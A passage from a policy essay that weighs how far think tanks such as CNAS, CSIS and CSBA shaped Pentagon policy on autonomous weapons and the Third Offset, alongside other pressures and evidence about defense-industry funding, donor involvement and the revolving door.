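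The Third Offset is the strongest case for think tank influence, but even there the ideas started inside the Pentagon. In *Interview with Greg Grant* (Manea, 2025), Grant, the aide who directed Work's senior panel on the strategy, said that proposals for making the Pentagon more innovative are "legion" and that officials ignore most of them unless Congress requires action. Asked about the strategy's intellectual roots, he named the war games of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment and the veterans of the 1970s effort, whom Work had consulted before he took office. Grant did not credit CNAS even though he is now an adjunct fellow there, which makes his answer more credible.

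CSBA had helped develop those war games. In the House Armed Services Committee's *Disclosure Form for Witnesses Concerning Federal Contract and Grant Information* (2013), it reported $5.3 million in contracts from the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment over fiscal years 2011 to 2013, for work that included war games, briefings and studies of "future warfare". An idea could therefore begin in a Pentagon office, go to a think tank under contract, and return to the Pentagon with a new deputy secretary. In that case, looking only at the last step would overstate the think tank's influence.

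If CNAS had never published *20YY*, Work would still have arrived at the Pentagon with the same views. CNAS gave him a year away from government, a co-author and an audience. That probably made his program clearer and easier to explain, a much smaller contribution than inventing the strategy.

Grant's recollections also show that asking whose idea came first can miss work that was influential but not original. Around the same time, David Ochmanek, a RAND analyst, was presenting the "Overmatch brief", commissioned by the Office of Net Assessment, on how the United States could lose a war with China or Russia. Grant said it contained nothing fundamentally new. But it used maps of missile ranges that anyone could understand, and he remembered senators grasping the problem as they turned the pages.

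The ten-year rule explains the timing of the 2023 revision but not the new definitions or the checks on weapons that use AI, which Horowitz and his colleagues chose to add. They did not adopt Allen's most distinctive proposal, advance approval of a developer's method for updating software.

The Pentagon's complaints about Anthropic explain NSPM-11 better than any think tank paper does, because the memorandum's provisions on suppliers closely match them. Anthropic therefore probably affected the memorandum more than CNAS or CSIS did, though in the opposite direction from what it wanted. Some institute may have advised the drafters privately, which would leave no public evidence for process tracing.

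### What else was pushing policy

China's and Russia's new weapons are the most obvious alternative explanation for the Third Offset. Both countries had built missiles and air defenses that could keep U.S. forces at a distance. Grant said that an outnumbered U.S. force fighting far from home needed some kind of advantage, and that it would never be numbers. But not all officials drew this conclusion. Gentile and colleagues write that calling China and Russia adversaries was still "somewhat heretical" at the time. They also note that they describe defense planners' perceptions and did not check whether U.S. intelligence agreed.

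The Chinese threat also doesn't explain why the Pentagon chose autonomy. CSBA's 2014 answer to the same threat relied heavily on stealth aircraft and submarines, and CSIS's 2023 war games led it to recommend more anti-ship missiles. A well-placed outsider has the best chance of influencing policy when officials agree on the problem but not on the solution.

Commercial AI explains the choice of autonomy better. Companies were making rapid progress in machine learning, and advisers on the Defense Science Board told Work that the technology was at a turning point. Gentile and colleagues add that most technical innovation was now happening in private companies, many of them uninterested in selling to the military. The pressure from commercial AI has grown since, and it probably explains much of the 2026 order. The think tanks were among many who noticed the change early.

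Ukraine's drone war came too late to have caused the 2012 directive, and CNAS published *20YY* weeks before Russia seized Crimea. The war is a much stronger explanation for Replicator and the policies of 2026. By 2023 Scharre was using figures from Ukraine to argue for what he had recommended in 2014, which suggests that the war persuaded people more than his papers did.

The military services mostly pushed the other way. Grant described a Navy that always wants more ships and an Air Force devoted to fighter jets, and both were used to fighting in ways that suited the weapons they already owned. This resistance helps explain why officials adopted the language of the Third Offset within months while purchases remained small.

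Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald make a broader argument in their 2025 book *The Hand Behind Unmanned*. According to the Hoover Institution's summary, they reject the view that the military adopts technology purely because it is better or cheaper, and emphasize beliefs, service identities and individual leaders. Coventry's 2026 review in the CIA's journal says they identify two beliefs that shape what the military buys: that technology advances in sudden leaps that reward whoever moves first, and that the public will not tolerate casualties, so the military should take people off the battlefield.

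If they are right, ideas matter, because the threats and inventions above had effects only through how people interpreted them. But think tanks were not the only source of these ideas, or even the main one. The Hoover Institution lists the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, the Vietnam War, the September 11 attacks and service identity among the influences the book traces.

### Who pays the think tanks

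Donors can also influence think tanks. Much of the public evidence about this comes from one researcher, Ben Freeman. In a 2020 study, *U.S. Government and Defense Contractors Fund Top 50 Think Tanks*, he added up what the government and defense contractors gave from 2014 to 2019 to the 50 U.S. institutes ranked highest in a University of Pennsylvania index. He relied mainly on the institutes' own disclosures, along with some press reports. He published the study for the Center for International Policy, a Washington group that, according to The Intercept (2021), accepts no military funding.

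The 50 institutes received more than $1.078 billion over six years. RAND, which runs research centers for the government, received $1.029 billion of it. The other 49 shared roughly $49 million, and CNAS received the largest share.

Freeman later moved to the Quincy Institute, a think tank that opposes what it calls an overly militarized foreign policy. There, he and Nick Cleveland-Stout built a public database of think tank funding. The Quincy Institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money*, published in 2025, covered 50 think tanks from 2019 to 2023. It reported more than $34.7 million in gifts from contractors and $1.49 billion from the government, with most of the government money again going to RAND. Freeman and Cleveland-Stout counted the 100 largest defense companies plus nine others, and used the lowest figure when a think tank published only a range. The online database, the Think Tank Funding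 Tracker, now has newer data.

| Study | What it counts | Period | CNAS | CSIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for International Policy | U.S. government and contractors | 2014–2019 | $8.9 million | $5.0 million |
| Quincy Institute | Contractors | 2019–2023 | $6.6 million | $4.1 million |
| Think Tank Funding Tracker | Contractors | Since 2019, as of March 2026 | $8.1 million | $6.2 million |
| Think Tank Funding Tracker | U.S. government | Since 2019, as of March 2026 | $4.9 million | Less than $2.7 million |

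The periods overlap, so the rows cannot be added together. All the figures are minimums.

CSBA is the hardest of the three to assess. Quincy's Think Tank Funding Tracker includes it, but not among the ten largest recipients in any category. That may only be because CSBA discloses less about its funding. It lists its sponsors of the past five years without amounts. On its 2013 House form, it reported about $6.2 million in federal contracts over three fiscal years, the last of them unfinished. That is more than Freeman could trace to CSIS from the government and contractors combined over six years.

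CSBA's list of funders gives no amounts, but it includes Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and General Atomics, as well as Saronic, which makes uncrewed boats, and Forterra, which makes self-driving military vehicles. It also includes the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, which is responsible for the directive on autonomy in weapons systems.

### What the figures can and cannot show

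These studies are good at showing possible conflicts of interest. In 2018 CNAS published a report that recommended buying 164 B-21 bombers instead of the planned 100. Northrop Grumman, which makes the B-21, was CNAS's largest donor in the period, giving nearly $2.4 million. CNAS listed the company on its website but did not mention the gift in the report, according to Responsible Statecraft's *New report shows more than $1B from war industry and govt* (2020).

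They are much worse at showing what the money changed. Northrop Grumman, for example, may have given to CNAS because its analysts already favored bombers. Freeman and Cleveland-Stout say that their data do not imply "any sort of causation". The Quincy Institute was less careful in its March 2026 *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War*, which suggested that its findings "might explain" why so many institutes had backed the war.

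The researchers also left out foundations, individuals and most private industries because they could not track them all. That excludes the money most relevant to the directive, since the MacArthur Foundation paid for the CNAS project on ethics and autonomy. It probably also excludes much of what AI companies give. Amazon, Google and Meta are on the latest CNAS donor list, but they are not among the nine companies that Quincy added to its list of large defense firms.

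That donor list, for the year to September 2025, also shows how varied CNAS's funders are. Four gave $500,000 or more: Northrop Grumman, Amazon, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, and Coefficient Giving, a foundation that funds work on AI risks. Anduril, which sells autonomous drones, gave between $100,000 and $249,999. These donors do not all want the same rules for autonomous weapons. But all except the foundation would gain if the Pentagon bought more AI, and none is known for campaigning for a ban.

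### When donors got close to the work

The best evidence of steering comes from documents that became public against the institutes' wishes. The two best-documented cases concern drone exports, not autonomy.

In late 2013 General Atomics, the maker of the Predator and Reaper drones, needed foreign customers because U.S. war spending was falling. Two of its staff joined a CSIS working group that met four times and had about 40 members, roughly a third of them from the U.S. military. One session covered "Political obstacles to export". The group's report, published in February 2014, recommended looser export rules and thanked General Atomics for its support. A year later the government announced it would allow some of these exports. This account comes from CorpWatch's *General Atomics Funded U.S. Think Tank That Promoted Increased Drone Exports*, which draws on reporting by The New York Times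 and the New England Center for Investigative Reporting. According to the Quincy Institute's *Defense Contractor Funded Think Tanks Dominate Ukraine Debate*, the Times also found that CSIS staff had initiated meetings with Defense Department officials.

John Hamre, the head of CSIS, replied that General Atomics' money was a membership fee, equal to about 5 percent of an average project, and was not for this report. General Atomics said CSIS had not shown it the findings before publication. Even if both replies are true, the company could have influenced the findings without seeing them if its staff had been in the room while the group discussed them. But Samuel Brannen, who wrote the report, had just spent four years at the Pentagon and may already have favored exports.

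The other case involved a foreign government. In 2016 the United Arab Emirates paid CNAS $250,000 for a private study of an international agreement that made it harder for the country to buy drones. Michèle Flournoy, then head of CNAS, sent the proposal to the Emirati ambassador and asked whether it was what he "had in mind". CNAS later published a separate report arguing that U.S. reluctance to sell drones drove countries to China, with the Emirates as an example, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Weapons makers, foreign states lavish $32 million on US think tanks*. The United States announced plans to sell the country armed drones in August 2020. The study is weak evidence about what caused that decision, which came four years later under a different president, but much stronger evidence about how closely a donor could be involved in a think tank's work.

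Most pressure is probably less direct. The Quincy Institute cites two scholars of nuclear policy, Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas, who interviewed dozens of current and former think tank staff and grant managers. One grant manager said that recipients know they may lose their funding if they are "very disloyal". A former analyst described the work as "a kind of propaganda". Nobody appears to have done similar interviews about autonomous weapons. A comparable study could ask former CNAS, CSIS and CSBA staff which papers on autonomy they decided not to write.

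### The think tanks' reply

CNAS states that it keeps "sole editorial direction and control" over its work, takes no institutional positions and does not lobby. It names its donors every year. CSIS's *Our Donors* covers everyone who gave $5,000 or more in fiscal 2025. Quincy gave both institutes four out of five stars for transparency, while 18 of the 50 institutes in its 2025 study disclosed no donors.

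Some institutes have disputed specific accusations. The Hudson Institute denied a claim in The New York Times that its staff had asked the shipbuilder Huntington Ingalls to fund a 2015 report on aircraft carriers.

Disclosure lets readers look for a conflict of interest, but it does not establish whether funders influenced the advice. Before Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute criticized Replicator to a House subcommittee in 2023, he disclosed that Northrop Grumman, Lockheed Martin and General Atomics funded Hudson. Replicator mostly bought from newer companies, so his criticism could have suited those donors. But he also asked for more spending on software to connect cheap drones, which did not obviously help the donors. The House requires witnesses to disclose such funding, though many ignore the rule, and the Senate does not.

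The claim that staff are free to disagree has some support. *20YY* argued for cheap machines, which went against the interests of companies that build bombers, submarines and aircraft carriers, though some of them also make drones. Several of these companies gave CNAS money between 2014 and 2019. Four years after *20YY*, another CNAS report called for more bombers. If donors had controlled the institute's conclusions, the two reports would probably have been more consistent.

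The clearest documented example of an author resisting a donor comes from the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank. The Emirati ambassador commented on a draft about U.S. policy toward Iran, and the author accepted some of his smaller changes but kept her main argument. Even so, a foreign donor had seen the draft before the public did. The Heritage Foundation chose a simpler remedy in 2024, when it decided to refuse money from the defense industry.

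RAND's rules bar it from accepting funds from companies whose main business is supplying the Pentagon, but the government pays for most of its work. These rules protect its analysts from contractors' influence better than from the Pentagon's.

### The revolving door

People who move between government and think tanks carry ideas more reliably than papers do. According to Responsible Statecraft, in 2002 the State Department described this "revolving door" as a strength.

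There is a good case that Pentagon experience helped in interpreting the directive, which is hard to understand without knowing how the department buys weapons. Scharre, who had worked there, quickly spotted the one-word change that loosened the waiver, while Human Rights Watch, which lacked his experience, had read the 2012 version as a moratorium.

The same experience gives former officials such as Scharre and Horowitz a reason to defend their own decisions. Both have been fairly candid about the directive's weak points. Readers can check their claims about the directive against its published text, but have no similar way to check a former official's assurances about classified reviews.

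Think tank staff may also want to return to government, an incentive that donor lists don't reveal. A scholar who hopes for a post in the next administration has a reason not to attack the officials who make appointments, even if the institute has never taken money from contractors. This may be one reason why scholars at CNAS and CSIS have mostly argued about how to control autonomous weapons, while the demand for a ban came from groups whose staff did not move into the Pentagon's policy office. But the Pentagon may also have hired people who already doubted that a ban would work.

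Under Hegseth the Pentagon has drawn more on companies and less on institutes. A Pentagon memo also barred service members from certain graduate programs and fellowships, apparently including some at CNAS, according to InfluenceWatch's *Center for a New American Security*, a profile on a conservative website. Hegseth said the change would give military leaders a "more rigorous and relevant education". Officers on such fellowships learn what outsiders think, and the institutes learn from them how the military works. Ending the fellowships would remove a possible source of bias, but future commanders would have fewer chances to hear the arguments for restraint from people outside their chain of command.
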